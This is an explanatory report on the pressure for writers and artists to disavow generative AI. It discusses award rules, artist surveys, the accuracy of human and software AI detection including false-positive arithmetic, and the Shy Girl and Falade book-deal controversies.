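# Pressure on creators to disavow AI, and the costs of demanding proof of human authorship

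## Why creators are asked to say they did not use AI

Generative AI software produces text, images or sound in response to a request, usually a typed one. Image generators became available to the general public in 2022, and ChatGPT was released at the end of that year. Since then, writers, illustrators and other creators have come under pressure to say that they do not use such software, and some people have asked them to prove it. The pressure comes from readers, buyers, contest organisers and, very often, fellow creators.

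The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association (SFWA) has written this demand into the rules for its Nebula Awards. Under the rules in SFWA's *Advocacy Corner* (2026), nominees must disclose on accepting a nomination if they used a large language model (LLM), the type of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, at any point in the writing. SFWA then disqualifies the work. A writer who accepts and stays on the ballot has therefore declared, in effect, that no LLM had a part in it.

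In this report, a work is *AI-generated* if a generative model produced words, images or sounds that appear in the finished work. It is *AI-assisted* if a person made the finished work but used a model for something else, such as research, ideas, feedback or corrections. A *disavowal* is a creator's public statement that they used no generative AI. A *disclosure* is a creator's statement that they did use it, ideally explaining how. *Exposure* happens when someone else discovers or publicly claims that a creator used AI without saying so. Because a claim is enough, exposure can also happen to someone who never used AI.

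### One writer's working day

One person can move between generated and assisted work several times in a day. Suppose a novelist searches the web one morning for how canal locks work. The search engine puts a paragraph written by a model at the top of the results, and she reads it without having asked for it. She then runs a spelling check. Around noon she asks a chatbot to outline the next chapter, dislikes the outline and keeps one idea from it. In the afternoon she pastes in a stiff paragraph, asks for a smoother version and keeps two of the new sentences. In the evening she has an image generator make a cover.

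The cover and two sentences of the book are AI-generated, and the outline makes the chapter AI-assisted. The search probably counts as assistance too. Whether the spelling check counts depends on the program, since older checkers work from word lists and fixed rules while newer writing tools may use an LLM. SFWA would disqualify the novel for the smoothed paragraph, because its guidance bars automated rewriting, but would generally accept the spelling check. The outline is on neither its list of barred uses nor its list of accepted ones. The rule about use "at any point during the writing process" seems to include the outline but not the cover, which isn't writing.

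Other organisers classify AI use differently. Japan's Nikkei Hoshi Shinichi Literary Award permits AI, and in 2026 its organisers listed the grand-prize story, *Genome Tower*, among the AI-assisted winners. According to Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature*, the author had apparently used AI only to invent the name of a fictional disease. If the name appears in the story, the text contains an AI-generated word, so even this small use is awkward to classify. Scholars also have difficulty with such questions. Oxford University Press's *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026) reported a survey in which 74% of researchers were unclear about when they should disclose AI use.

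Part of the trouble is the word "AI". Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that it does not refer to a well-defined class of things, since people use it for computational methods, particular models, finished applications and imagined future systems, often switching between these meanings without noticing. A reader who asks a novelist "did you use AI?" may have a machine-written chapter in mind, while the novelist may be thinking of a search engine.

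### How the norm formed

Visual artists objected first, including some who had tried the early image generators out of curiosity. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026), a survey of 378 professionals, describes an illustrator who experimented with Midjourney and a similar service while they were still in testing, and stopped on learning that the makers had used artists' work without permission. In December 2022, artists filled ArtStation, a site where professionals post their portfolios, with copies of a protest image against AI pictures. Artists added "No AI" badges to their profiles, and some novelists began to print a notice in their books saying that no AI had been used in the writing and forbidding anyone to use the text to train AI. In February 2023, the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* closed to submissions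 because it was receiving so many machine-written stories.

By September 2023, the norm against using AI was strong enough that a group of professional artists who work with generative AI complained about it to the US Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer. In a letter that Creative Commons released and Techdirt reprinted in *Artists Who Use AI In Their Work Ask Congress*, they wrote that many individual artists were "afraid of backlash if they so much as touch these important new tools."

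Formal rules came later, and members often pushed for them. In July 2024 the Science Fiction and Fantasy Poetry Association banned all works made with generative AI from its publications and awards, after a member vote reported in Locus's *SFPA Announcement* (2024).

The Nebula rule went through two versions in one day. On 19 December 2025 SFWA (2025) announced that it would exclude only works "wholly written" with LLM tools. Other nominees would disclose their LLM use, and voters would decide how much it mattered. Gizmodo's *Nebula Awards Yelled at Until They Completely Ban Use of AI* recounts that authors and fans condemned this as a half measure. Within hours the board voted again, and SFWA's *Amended Rules for the Nebula Awards* (2025) extended the ban to works written "wholly or partially" by an LLM. Nominees still had to disclose any use, but now only those who disavowed it could stay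 on the ballot. SFWA apologised three days later.

Elsewhere, people acted on the norm before it was written into the rules. Literary Hub's *Everyone is an AI Cop Now* noted that the Commonwealth Short Story Prize had no clause on AI in its 2026 entry rules, but still called the ban seemingly obvious. When readers questioned one of the winning stories, the Commonwealth Foundation replied that all the shortlisted writers had personally stated that they used no AI. On 11 November 2026, after clearing its own winner of a similar suspicion, the Caine Prize for African Writing announced on its *Press* page that it would require an AI declaration for every story publishers submit to the 2027 award and another from every shortlisted writer.

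### The case for asking

Many of those who ask creators to disavow AI object to how companies built the models. The poetry association said that it could not support tools whose makers had exploited the work of others "without their consent or compensation." Writer's Digest made the same complaint in *How Writers Can Protect Their Work From AI Exploitation*, saying that companies took copyrighted text without permission from most of its creators and profit while those creators go unpaid. On this view, using a model to suggest a plot is as objectionable as using it to write a page, because either use rewards the company, which is why the strictest rules also cover brainstorming. SFWA encountered disagreement on this point when it surveyed writers in the winter of 2025–26. One answer they could choose was that there is no ethical way for writers to use AI, because its makers relied on piracy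 or because it harms the environment and marginalised people. Another was that AI is fine for anything except the writing itself, since only the words on the page matter.

Another worry is losing work. Jiang and colleagues found that 80% of their respondents believed they were competing with generative AI, and 90% thought it had reduced their opportunities for income. 54% said their income had suffered, while 43% reported no effect. One art director wrote, "They fired me." These are the artists' own judgements, and the survey cannot separate the effect of AI from that of a bad year in games or publishing. But they explain why a colleague's use of an image generator can look like strike-breaking. By this reasoning, the novelist's generated cover matters far more than her outline, because an illustrator might have had the job.

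Another reason is that some buyers pay for a picture or a book partly because a person made it. One comics artist told Jiang and colleagues that many clients came "in part because I do not use generative AI." If such a client receives a generated picture, they have paid for labour that nobody did, however good it looks. Clients can't reliably tell by looking, so honest sellers have to say that they didn't use AI, or buyers will treat them the same as dishonest ones. In *So...how can you prove your work's not AI-generated?*, the novelist Andrea Bartz makes this argument for books, warning of "a rapid erosion of trust between authors and readers" as machine text gets harder to tell from human text. Bartz also has a stake in the question of consent, as a lead plaintiff in the copyright suit that the AI company Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion in 2025. Clients in the survey who discouraged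 AI mostly cited copyright, quality and reputation, and some had confidentiality agreements to protect.

The last reason is volume. A model can produce a story in seconds, but an editor needs as long to read it as one that took a month to write. Readers now face the same problem across the web that *Clarkesworld* faced in its inbox. Luccioni and LaCroix cite an estimate that 35% of new websites are AI-generated or AI-assisted. This makes human work harder to find. A declaration at least gives organisers grounds to remove a work if they learn that its author lied.

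### The case against, and the pressure from the other side

Many creators face the opposite demand at work, to use AI. When Jiang and colleagues asked whether bosses or clients encouraged or discouraged AI, roughly a third of respondents reported encouragement, a third discouragement, and 32% neither. Freelancers mostly met discouragement. Encouragement came mainly in salaried jobs, where one respondent's former boss had announced that "employees who want a future in this company need to embrace Ai." A third of respondents said that clients or employers now expected faster turnaround. One illustrator got both messages, with publishing clients strictly enforcing a ban and advertising clients being much looser. Jiang and colleagues also cite a survey of the Latin American publishing industry in which workers resisted AI more than their bosses did. Creators who get conflicting messages may be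 unable to give one public answer that suits all their clients and employers.

Some creators object on principle that using a lawful tool is their own business if the work is good. Mack Collier, who writes a small Substack newsletter, told readers he would not apologise for using AI, because it improved the structure of his posts and let him write more; 404 Media quoted him in *Substackers say new AI detection tool is a witch hunt*. The artists who wrote to Schumer added that their critics wrongly describe the process as typing in prompts, and that all artists build on earlier work. One signatory, the art director Rob Sheridan, granted that corporations will use AI to cut jobs. He thought the remedy was labour organising and wider economic reform, and that restricting the tools would mostly deny small creators an opportunity.

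Three French technology entrepreneurs made the same argument in October 2026, when they launched the Prix Pascal for fiction written with AI. "Only the work itself matters," they declared, as quoted in The Straits Times article *New literary prize launched for books ‘written with AI’* (2026). Yet the same sentence required the work to be co-written with an AI, so eligibility also depends on how a book was written. Katie Dancey-Downs, in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, replied that the venture sends exactly the wrong message at a time when publishers are dropping authors accused of using AI.

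The objection works better against some reasons than others. It is strong against a ban that treats a discarded AI outline the same as a generated chapter. The writer Erin Underwood made this case to SFWA in an open letter, arguing that some uses of AI should not affect eligibility and others should decide it. The objection is weaker against a client who wanted a person's labour, because that reason doesn't depend on the quality of the result. Looking at the finished work also can't settle the more basic disagreement over consent, which is about whether training a model on pictures is more like an art student learning from them or a company taking materials without paying.

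Jane Friedman, who reports on the publishing business, calls policies like the Nebula rule "punitive transparency" because the organiser asks for openness and then penalises it. In *Nebula Awards prohibit LLM use at any point during the writing process*, Friedman (2025) expects this to encourage lying by writers who think nobody can detect what they did. If she is right, the rule will exclude writers who admit to using an LLM or are careless enough to be caught, while those who successfully hide it remain eligible. SFWA concedes that it cannot perfectly determine who used an LLM and relies on authors' good faith.

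### How common refusal is

The most quoted figures on refusal come from the survey by Jiang and colleagues. Luccioni and LaCroix summarise it as finding that 99% of artists disliked AI and 85% "completely refused to use it at all." The survey did find that 99% of respondents disliked generative AI, and 92% disliked it strongly, but the 85% are artists who never use it *in their work*. For image generators alone, the share was 88%. Not all of these artists refuse on principle. One illustrator had tried the tools for stills and short animations and given up because the results were unusable.

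These numbers depend partly on how the team found its respondents. Between October 2025 and January 2026, they recruited 35 people through flyers at a convention for professional artists and through artists whom Jiang, also a professional illustrator, trusted. The other 343 came through a screening form that artists in Jiang's network shared on Bluesky, Twitter, Tumblr, Discord and Instagram. Those applicants had to show evidence of professional work, such as a portfolio, before they received a personal link to the survey. Respondents were not paid. Any income from visual art was enough to qualify, though three quarters of those who answered the question (279 of 372) lived mainly from their art.

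The team checked carefully that the respondents were artists, but the sample was not random, and they do not present it as such. Most respondents lived in the United States (218), Europe (80) or Canada (38). They knew that the survey concerned AI's effects on their workplaces, and the team warn that this may have attracted people with strong and negative views. About two thirds identified as LGBTQ+ and a quarter as disabled. That probably matters too, because *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists who resist generative AI, cites evidence that transgender, non-binary and disabled people in the US view AI much more negatively than members of dominant groups. Artists who quietly use image generators also have little reason to volunteer. One respondent called being caught with AI art "a death sentence as an illustrator in any serious field."

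The 99% is therefore good evidence of near-unanimity in the online, mostly North American and European circles where the demand for disavowal is loudest, but weak evidence about artists in general. Studies that recruit differently get different results. *ORIBA* (2025) had artists who design their own characters try out a chatbot that plays those characters. Their attitude to AI dialogue systems averaged 4.07, against 3.07 for image generation, on which their opinions varied far more. People who agree to test an AI tool are, however, more favourable to AI than most. Writers also use AI in contests that don't penalise them for it. Yu reports that the organisers of the 2026 Hoshi award counted 491 of the 2,107 stories submitted, or about 23%, as partly created with AI.

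## How readers, viewers and software come to suspect AI use

Someone who doubts that a person made a book or a picture usually has only the finished work to go on. The style may remind them of a chatbot or an image generator, or they may find a mistake that a person would be unlikely to make, such as a sixth finger in a picture or a chatbot's reply left in a chapter. Some run the work through an AI detector, software that estimates whether a model produced a text or image, and treat the score as a finding. The reliability of these methods depends heavily on who is looking and which software they use.

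### Recognising a style

The stylistic signs of AI writing, or "tells", include favourite words, sentence patterns and stock endings. Most readers are poor at using them. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) summarises earlier experiments. In one set, 4,600 participants correctly sorted human and AI-written self-presentations 50–52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In another experiment, which used text from GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, training raised accuracy to only about 55%. With poetry, readers were right 46.6% of the time and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty.

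People who often write with chatbots are much better at recognizing AI text than people who don't. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to read 300 short non-fiction articles, half from American newspapers and magazines and half written by models from the same headlines. In the first round of 60 articles, four people who did not use chatbots for writing caught 57% of the AI articles but wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones. They rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five people who regularly wrote or edited with chatbots caught 93% and wrongly flagged about 4%. Across all 300 articles, the majority vote of these five made one mistake, missing an AI article. They had no training, and some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or "humanized", which means rewritten to hide their origin.

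The inexperienced readers took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. The experienced ones knew which words models overused at the time ("testament", "crucial", "vibrant") and noticed formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic conclusions. They also noticed that journalists repeat "says", while a model's article tends to vary it with "notes" or "explains".

This is good evidence that the skill exists, but it comes from five people, four of whom the researchers recruited because their backgrounds resembled that of the first high scorer. They were also less reliable individually than as a panel. One caught only 5 of 30 articles by o1-pro, then a new OpenAI model, and none of the 30 humanized ones. Another wrongly accused 9 of 30 human writers in a single round. Online accusations often begin with one reader whose accuracy nobody has checked, and the models have changed several times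 since the study.

Professional reading experience alone seems to help only somewhat. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, asked five admissions officers at an American master's programme to rate 100 application essays for signs of AI. The officers' ratings would rank a random AI essay as more likely to be AI-written than a random human essay about 70% of the time. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating. The 70% figure is approximate because the researchers had to rely on a detector to decide which essays were AI-written.

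A text can have the tells of AI writing even if its author didn't use AI, because models learned from human writing and people now read a great deal of model writing. Readers also disagree about what the tells are. Russell's experienced readers treated flawless grammar as a sign of AI, while some of the Amazon reviewers Dibia studied treated bad grammar as one.

### Looking at pictures

*Seeing is not always believing* (2023) found that people misclassified 38.7% of images, a figure researchers often quote. The best participant got 73% right and the worst 40%, and participants mistook about a third of the real photographs for AI images. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025) got a similar result from a far larger group in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*. They analysed an online game in which more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements during one week of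 August 2024, and 62% of the judgements were correct.

The three images that players most often got wrong were all real photographs. Only 12.6% of players recognised the most misjudged one as real. It showed American troops in Afghanistan beside a helicopter, in unusual light, with the rotor blades frozen by a fast shutter. Roca and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, suggest that people have learned to associate AI with a polished studio look. That would make good photographers more likely to be suspected than careless ones. The same association leads people to accept AI images as real when they look amateurish.

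Accuracy falls further when researchers choose difficult cases. In Pavão (2025), *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, 165 people were right 54% of the time and improved little with repeated attempts. Experience may still help, as participants in *Human vs. AI* (2024) who had viewed and made more AI images were better at spotting them. All four studies used photographs and images that imitate photographs. In illustration, odd anatomy and impossible light are often deliberate, so these percentages are only a rough guide to how well people judge drawings. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (Shen, Carrera and colleagues, 2026), a study of disputes between artists and their clients, cites the 38.7% and 62% figures and concludes that inspecting a finished image cannot reliably establish whether a person made it.

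Visible errors are better evidence than a general impression. Researchers at Northwestern University ran an experiment with more than 50,000 people and classified the common faults in AI images. Kellogg Insight, the magazine of the university's business school, gives extra fingers and overly smooth skin and hair as examples. According to the magazine, some AI images have no such faults and look just like real photographs. In books, the equivalent errors include a chatbot's answer copied in whole, a generated illustration that makes no sense, or an author who seems not to exist.

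A chatbot's reply in the middle of a chapter is close to proof that model output got into the book, but it doesn't show how much of the rest came from a model. The absence of errors shows very little, because newer generators make fewer of them and a careful user removes the rest. Viewers can also mistake something merely strange for an error. Daniel John made this complaint in *The Hamnet Netflix controversy proves AI accusations are getting out of hand* (2026), writing that "just because you don't recognise something, doesn't mean it's AI."

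### What Amazon reviewers cite

Experiments ask people to look for AI, but Dibia studied readers who raised the subject themselves, in reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers collected between 28 February and 7 March 2026. The books came from three categories about AI, two technical categories not about AI (computer security and programming languages), and three non-technical categories (American history, motivational self-help and gardening). Dibia took the reviews that Amazon ranks as most helpful and concentrated on the 863 that gave one to three stars. A language model scored each review from 1 to 10 for how strongly the reviewer suspected that AI had written the book, and a score of 5 or more counted as an accusation. Dibia scored 50 reviews without seeing the model's scores, and agreed with the model on 49 of them about whether the review made an accusation.

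Of the 863 critical reviews, 38 (4.4%) cited AI authorship. The share was 35.1% for books on generative AI (13 of 37 reviews) and 5.7% for gardening (8 of 141). Computer security came next at 5.4%, and no other category exceeded 3.1%. The 35.1% figure is based on few reviews, and all 13 accusations concern three books, so it reflects those books more than the genre.

There are two obvious explanations for the concentration. Books about generative AI may really contain more AI text, which would fit with self-published books in the sample drawing more suspicion than those from established publishers. The subject may also prompt readers to suspect AI. Among reviews that complained strongly of shallow content, 13.0% also blamed AI when the book was in one of the three AI categories, compared with 7.0% for the other technical books and 4.4% for the non-technical ones. The groups differ in other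 ways, including their publishers, so this comparison can't show how much each explanation contributes.

Dibia distinguishes two ways in which reviewers make the accusation. In one, which the study calls *ambient* suspicion, a lone reviewer uses "AI-generated" to mean generic or repetitive writing. One reviewer in 2024 said that most of a book published in 2018 was AI-generated, and another in 2025 said that a 2019 book read as though copied from ChatGPT. Neither book can contain text from ChatGPT, which did not exist when they were published. These are the only two accusations in the sample that the publication date alone disproves.

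Suspicion is *corroborated* when several reviewers of one book independently give concrete evidence. Reviewers of a gardening guide said that its author did not exist and that it had photographs of the wrong plants. Reviewers of a colouring book pointed to pictures that stopped making sense once they began to colour them. Eight books drew two or more accusations, and reviewers cited production evidence of this sort for four of them. The number of accusations alone isn't enough. The other four books included a computer security exam guide from an established publisher, which four reviewers accused without citing any such evidence. Exam guides follow a published syllabus and tend to be formulaic whoever writes them.

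Concrete evidence was rare. Dibia coded 36 of the accusing reviews by their main reason (the other two turned out not to mention AI). Eight cited prose style, seven cited shallow content and seven gave no evidence. Only four cited visible AI output, and only three cited an author who seemed not to exist. The remaining seven cited poor writing, factual errors or a departure from the author's usual style.

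Nobody knows which of the 78 books contain AI text, so the study can't show how often the reviewers were right. Its sample favours prominent, critical reviews, so it exaggerates how much readers in general complain about AI. The difference between technical and non-technical books is also uncertain, because it reverses when Dibia counts only books from 2023 onwards. The suspicion had no visible commercial effect among these books, all of which were already bestsellers. Accused books ranked no lower than the others, and the most accused one averaged 4.1 stars.

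### How detectors work

The oldest kind of text detector relies on the fact that language models tend to choose probable words. The software runs the text through a language model and records how probable that model finds each word, given the words before it. For a text of n words, the average is

L = (1/n) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

where wᵢ is the i-th word. A high L means predictable text, which the detector treats as a sign of AI. *Perplexity*, a term that often comes up in accusations, is the same quantity turned round (e to the power of −L), so AI text tends to have low perplexity. Some detectors also measure *burstiness*, or how much the sentences vary. The weakness is that plain or conventional human prose is predictable too. Newer methods of this family correct for it by comparing the probabilities that two different models give to the same text.

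Most commercial detectors now use a neural network trained on many labelled examples of human and AI text to tell the two apart. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes how the company Pangram trains its network. Pangram pairs human texts with closely matching AI texts, so that the network can't succeed by learning differences of topic, and keeps retraining it on the examples that are hard for it to classify. There are conflicting descriptions of how GPTZero, another leading product, works. The same paper calls it a neural classifier, while Epoch AI, a research group, writes that it relies on perplexity and burstiness. Outsiders can't inspect either product to check.

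Whatever its method, detection software scores a text and flags it as AI-written if the score is above a threshold. A human text flagged this way is a *false positive*. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more AI text through. The scores are also easy to misread. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out that nobody has independently established that the percentage Pangram reports is the proportion of the text that AI wrote.

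Image detectors are also classifiers, but they respond to different things than human viewers do. The detector in *Human vs. AI* reacted mostly to fine detail and the edges of objects, and the areas it used barely overlapped with those people pointed to. Roca and colleagues report that their detector was right more than 95% of the time on both real and AI images. However, they built it themselves and tested it on the kind of image used in their game, so an illustrator can't infer much from that figure.

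### How often text detectors are wrong

The best commercial text detectors have done well in independent tests. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three of them on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including 1,000 excerpts from old novels. On the novels, Pangram flagged no excerpts as AI-written, and GPTZero and Originality.ai each flagged under 0.5%. RoBERTa, a free detector built to recognise an older model, wrongly flagged 53%. Epoch AI tested the versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all written before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction.

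That last result is much worse than Originality.ai's in the earlier study, which may be partly due to the method. Jabarian and Imas set a separate threshold for each genre, choosing the one that worked best on the texts they were testing. Epoch AI used each product's default verdict, which is also what a suspicious reader would get. Even zero errors in 495 passages is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%.

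Isley and colleagues ran two AI detectors on application essays from 2020–22, before applicants could realistically have used ChatGPT, so any flag was an error. The error rate depends heavily on how errors are counted. Both detectors can return "Mixed" as well as "AI" and "Human", so the rate changes if "Mixed" counts as a flag. Each applicant had also submitted several essays, so the share of applicants flagged at least once can be higher than the share of essays flagged.

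| Test on human text | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, old novels, tuned thresholds | 0% | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Epoch AI, modern fiction, default verdicts | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Isley and colleagues, per essay, "AI" only | 0–0.1% | 0.1–0.3% | not tested |
| Isley and colleagues, per essay, "AI" or "Mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 1.0–1.6% | not tested |
| Isley and colleagues, per applicant, "AI" or "Mixed" | 6.3–11.9% | 4.7–6.8% | not tested |

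*Ranges are the lowest and highest yearly rates. The GPTZero figures for "AI" count only high-confidence verdicts, and those that include "Mixed" count verdicts of any confidence.*

So the same software can look almost faultless or quite dangerous, depending on how it is used. An accuser who tests every story a writer has published and treats one "Mixed" result as proof uses it in the way that produces the bottom row.

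AI detectors also give conflicting results. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared GPTZero and Pangram on 1,000 articles and found that they differed on 118. Pangram labeled 108 of those AI, while GPTZero labeled them human. The result for a given writer can therefore depend on which detector the accuser uses.

Detectors miss AI text more often than they flag human text, at least when the user makes some effort, so a clean score is weak evidence that a person wrote the text. In Epoch AI's test, all three detectors caught nearly everything that models wrote from a simple request, but missed 10–18% of passages in which a model imitated a particular author after reading five samples. Fiction was easier to catch than science, with 1–5% missed. Dibia cites a test on literary prose in which leading detectors caught 97% of ordinary model output,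 but only 3% of the output from a model further trained on one author's books.

### Writers working in a second language

In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that seven popular detectors wrongly flagged as AI-generated more than half of a set of English test essays by non-native speakers, but made almost no errors on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reprints the result. The flagged essays had low perplexity, probably because their writers used a smaller range of words. Asking ChatGPT to make the vocabulary sound more native reduced the false flags.

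Newer evidence shows that this finding depends on the software, though people still quote it against detectors in general. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts written by non-native speakers from 2018 to 2022 and supplied by an editing company that employs one of the researchers. False positive rates ranged from 0.0% to 100.0%. The four detectors that use simple word statistics flagged nearly everything, while several that compare probabilities in subtler ways flagged under 1%. Professional human editing raised one detector's false positive rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%.

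None of those 13 detectors was a leading commercial product. Isley and colleagues used two that were, and found no sign of more false positives among international applicants or people who had taken English language tests. The old bias therefore seems to have largely gone from the best detectors, at least for application essays. It remains severe in some free ones, and accusers rarely say which kind they used.

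### Edited text, and who put it there

Detector results are hardest to interpret for human text that AI has edited. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran 306 summaries of scholarly papers from 2013–15 through Pangram and GPTZero, and neither flagged any. After a model improved the prose of each summary, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. When the model instead wrote new summaries from the full articles, the figures were 97% and 84%. An earlier study, *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), found that after one model had made extremely minor edits to human texts, GPTZero flagged 65% and Pangram 43%.

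Karr and colleagues treat such flags as a danger to honest writers. But their prompt asked for a rewrite that sounded better and changed at least something, which goes beyond correcting grammar, so the software was right to detect that a model had changed the wording. Whether the flag is unfair depends on the rule. The Nebula rules bar automated rewriting, so a flag would be correct for the novelist in the previous section who kept two smoothed sentences, if the software detected so small a change. In a contest that allows polishing, the same flag would lead to a false accusation. An organiser can't tell from the score which case they have. When Karr and colleagues ran the AI versions through a commercial humanizer, the two detectors flagged fewer than 4% of them. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram robust against a different humanizer, so detection rates may change again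 with the next version of a detector or humanizer.

A score also cannot show who put the AI text there, because the software receives only the words. It would return the same number whether a novelist pasted in a chatbot's paragraph, a freelance editor ran her chapter through a chatbot without telling her, or a translator did so for the foreign edition. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, Pangram states in its documentation that the detector is not meant to judge AI translations or reference sections, and that text extracted from PDF files may cause errors.

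Suspected AI use is also harder to check than plagiarism. A plagiarism checker can show the passage that someone copied, and anyone can compare the two texts. An AI detector gives an accused writer only a score to dispute. Chambers and Kelley (2026) note in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* that a detector can't cite comparable evidence.

### What a flag is worth

Even with a low error rate, many of a detector's accusations can be false if few of the tested works contain AI text. Suppose, for illustration, that a publisher tests 1,000 manuscripts, 100 of which contain AI text, and the detector catches 90 of those. If it also flags 1% of the 900 human manuscripts, 9 of the 99 flagged authors are innocent. At a 5% false positive rate, 45 of 135 are.

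| Manuscripts with AI text | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Innocent among the flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 90 | 9 | 9 of 99 (9%) |
| 10% | 5% | 90 | 45 | 45 of 135 (33%) |
| 2% | 1% | 18 | about 10 | about 10 of 28 (35%) |
| 2% | 0.1% | 18 | about 1 | about 1 of 19 (5%) |

If b is the share of works with AI text, d the share of those that the detector catches and f the false positive rate, the share of flagged works that are innocent is (1 − b)f ÷ [(1 − b)f + bd]. The third row surprises people. Even with a detector that clears 99% of human writers, more than a third of the accused would be innocent, because so few works contain AI text. The last row uses a false positive rate closer to the best results for a plain "AI" verdict, and the problem mostly disappears. Much of the argument over detectors depends on which row applies, and an organiser rarely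 knows what share of entries contain AI text.

Accusers might reply that they test only manuscripts that already look suspicious, which helps if the suspicion is accurate. At the rates from the first round of Russell's experiment, which come from very few readers, inexperienced readers would suspect about 522 of the same 1,000 manuscripts, 10% of which contain AI text. About 57 of those 522, or 11%, would contain it, which is hardly better than picking at random. Experienced readers would suspect about 129, of which 93, or 72%, would contain it. A detector flag is therefore much stronger evidence when it follows an experienced reader's doubts than when it follows an ordinary reader's, unless the reader and the software are both reacting to the same harmless habit of style.

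## What happened to writers and artists who were accused

Many people who suspect that a machine wrote a book only say so in a review, and those complaints had no visible effect on the sales ranks of the Amazon bestsellers Dibia studied. The consequences are more serious when a publisher, agent, prize jury or forum moderator shares the suspicion, because they can withdraw the work. In 2026 publishers and agents dropped several novels over such suspicions, mostly without establishing how the author had written the book, and some admitted that they hadn't established this.

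### Mia Ballard's *Shy Girl*

Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. Orbit, an imprint of the publisher Hachette, then bought the book. Hachette's British arm released it that autumn, and an American edition was due in spring 2026.

The accusations against the horror novel began before Hachette published it. As the literary scholar Natalie Wall recounts in *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns*, a Reddit user who claimed to be a book editor posted in mid-2025 that the style suggested AI. The user complained that nearly every noun had an adjective in front of it and that descriptions came in lists of three. Readers on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube repeated the complaint.

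Max Spero, a founder of the detector company Pangram, later ran a test that suggested AI had generated 78% of the text, according to The Week's *Shy Girl and the 'uncertain new era' of AI books*. The New York Times used several detection tools and noted gaps in logic, melodramatic adjectives and, again, groups of three. Some of this evidence therefore concerns the same habits of style the Reddit user had noticed. But Pangram has flagged very few human-written novels in independent tests, so a score of 78% is hard to dismiss.

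Ballard denied using AI and said that someone else had. Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026) describes that person as a friend who edited the book and used AI without telling her. Wall describes an acquaintance Ballard had hired to work on the self-published version. Ballard told the Times that the affair had ruined her name "for something I didn't even personally do" and that her mental health was at an all-time low. She took her social media accounts offline and said she was pursuing legal action. She still denied using AI in November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a WIRED report.

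Hachette cancelled the American edition and discontinued the British one in March 2026, a day after the Times presented its evidence, according to The Washington Times (2026). The company told the trade newsletter Publishers Lunch that Orbit had decided to cancel before the Times article appeared, as Somers (2026) reports in *Hachette Cancels ‘Shy Girl’ For Being AI Generated*. Both statements can be true, since the newspaper approached Hachette before it published. Hachette said it had reviewed the text at length but did not say definitively whether the accusations were correct. Thad McIlroy, a publishing consultant, suspected that someone at Hachette had known about the online discussion, because publishers buy self-published books mainly for their sales and the talk around them. He thought Hachette had left Ballard without a chance to defend herself.

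Ballard's own explanation implies that a model wrote or rewrote part of *Shy Girl*, so the book probably contains AI text. It remains unclear whether Ballard put it there, and the detector score can't settle this because it would be the same whoever had used the chatbot.

### Jerry Falade's *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*

By July 2026, Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry at Southern Methodist University, had a publishing deal for his first novel, *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, about a man from Lagos who moves to Houston and gets involved with a drug cartel. Fourteen publishers bid for it. Minotaur Books, a Macmillan imprint, won with a two-book offer reported as $2.4 million (Arts Lounge NYC, 2026), though reports range from $2 million to $4 million.

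Another editor raised the first doubts midway through the submission process, according to KERA's *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026). Falade's agent, Marc Gerald, said Falade then gave conflicting answers about his use of AI. Neither the editor nor the agency has said publicly what in the manuscript caused concern. Gerald says his agency, Europa Content, did not run an AI detector on the manuscript because Falade's explanation had seemed clear and credible at the time.

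According to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026), a blog essay on the case, some trade publications ran the manuscript through Pangram, an AI detector. Falade says a journalist also submitted it to detection software without his consent, and that the report listed 46 em dashes and 18 sentences of the form "not X, but Y". Those counts mean very little without a comparison with other crime novels of the same length.

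Falade called himself "definitely innocent". He said he had run a model on his own computer for research, including questions about the chemistry of disposing of a body, but that the story and the writing were his. He cited time-stamped drafts, written notes and dated WhatsApp messages as evidence. He also said nobody had asked him about AI, which his agents contradict. He attributed some of the scrutiny to his being Black.

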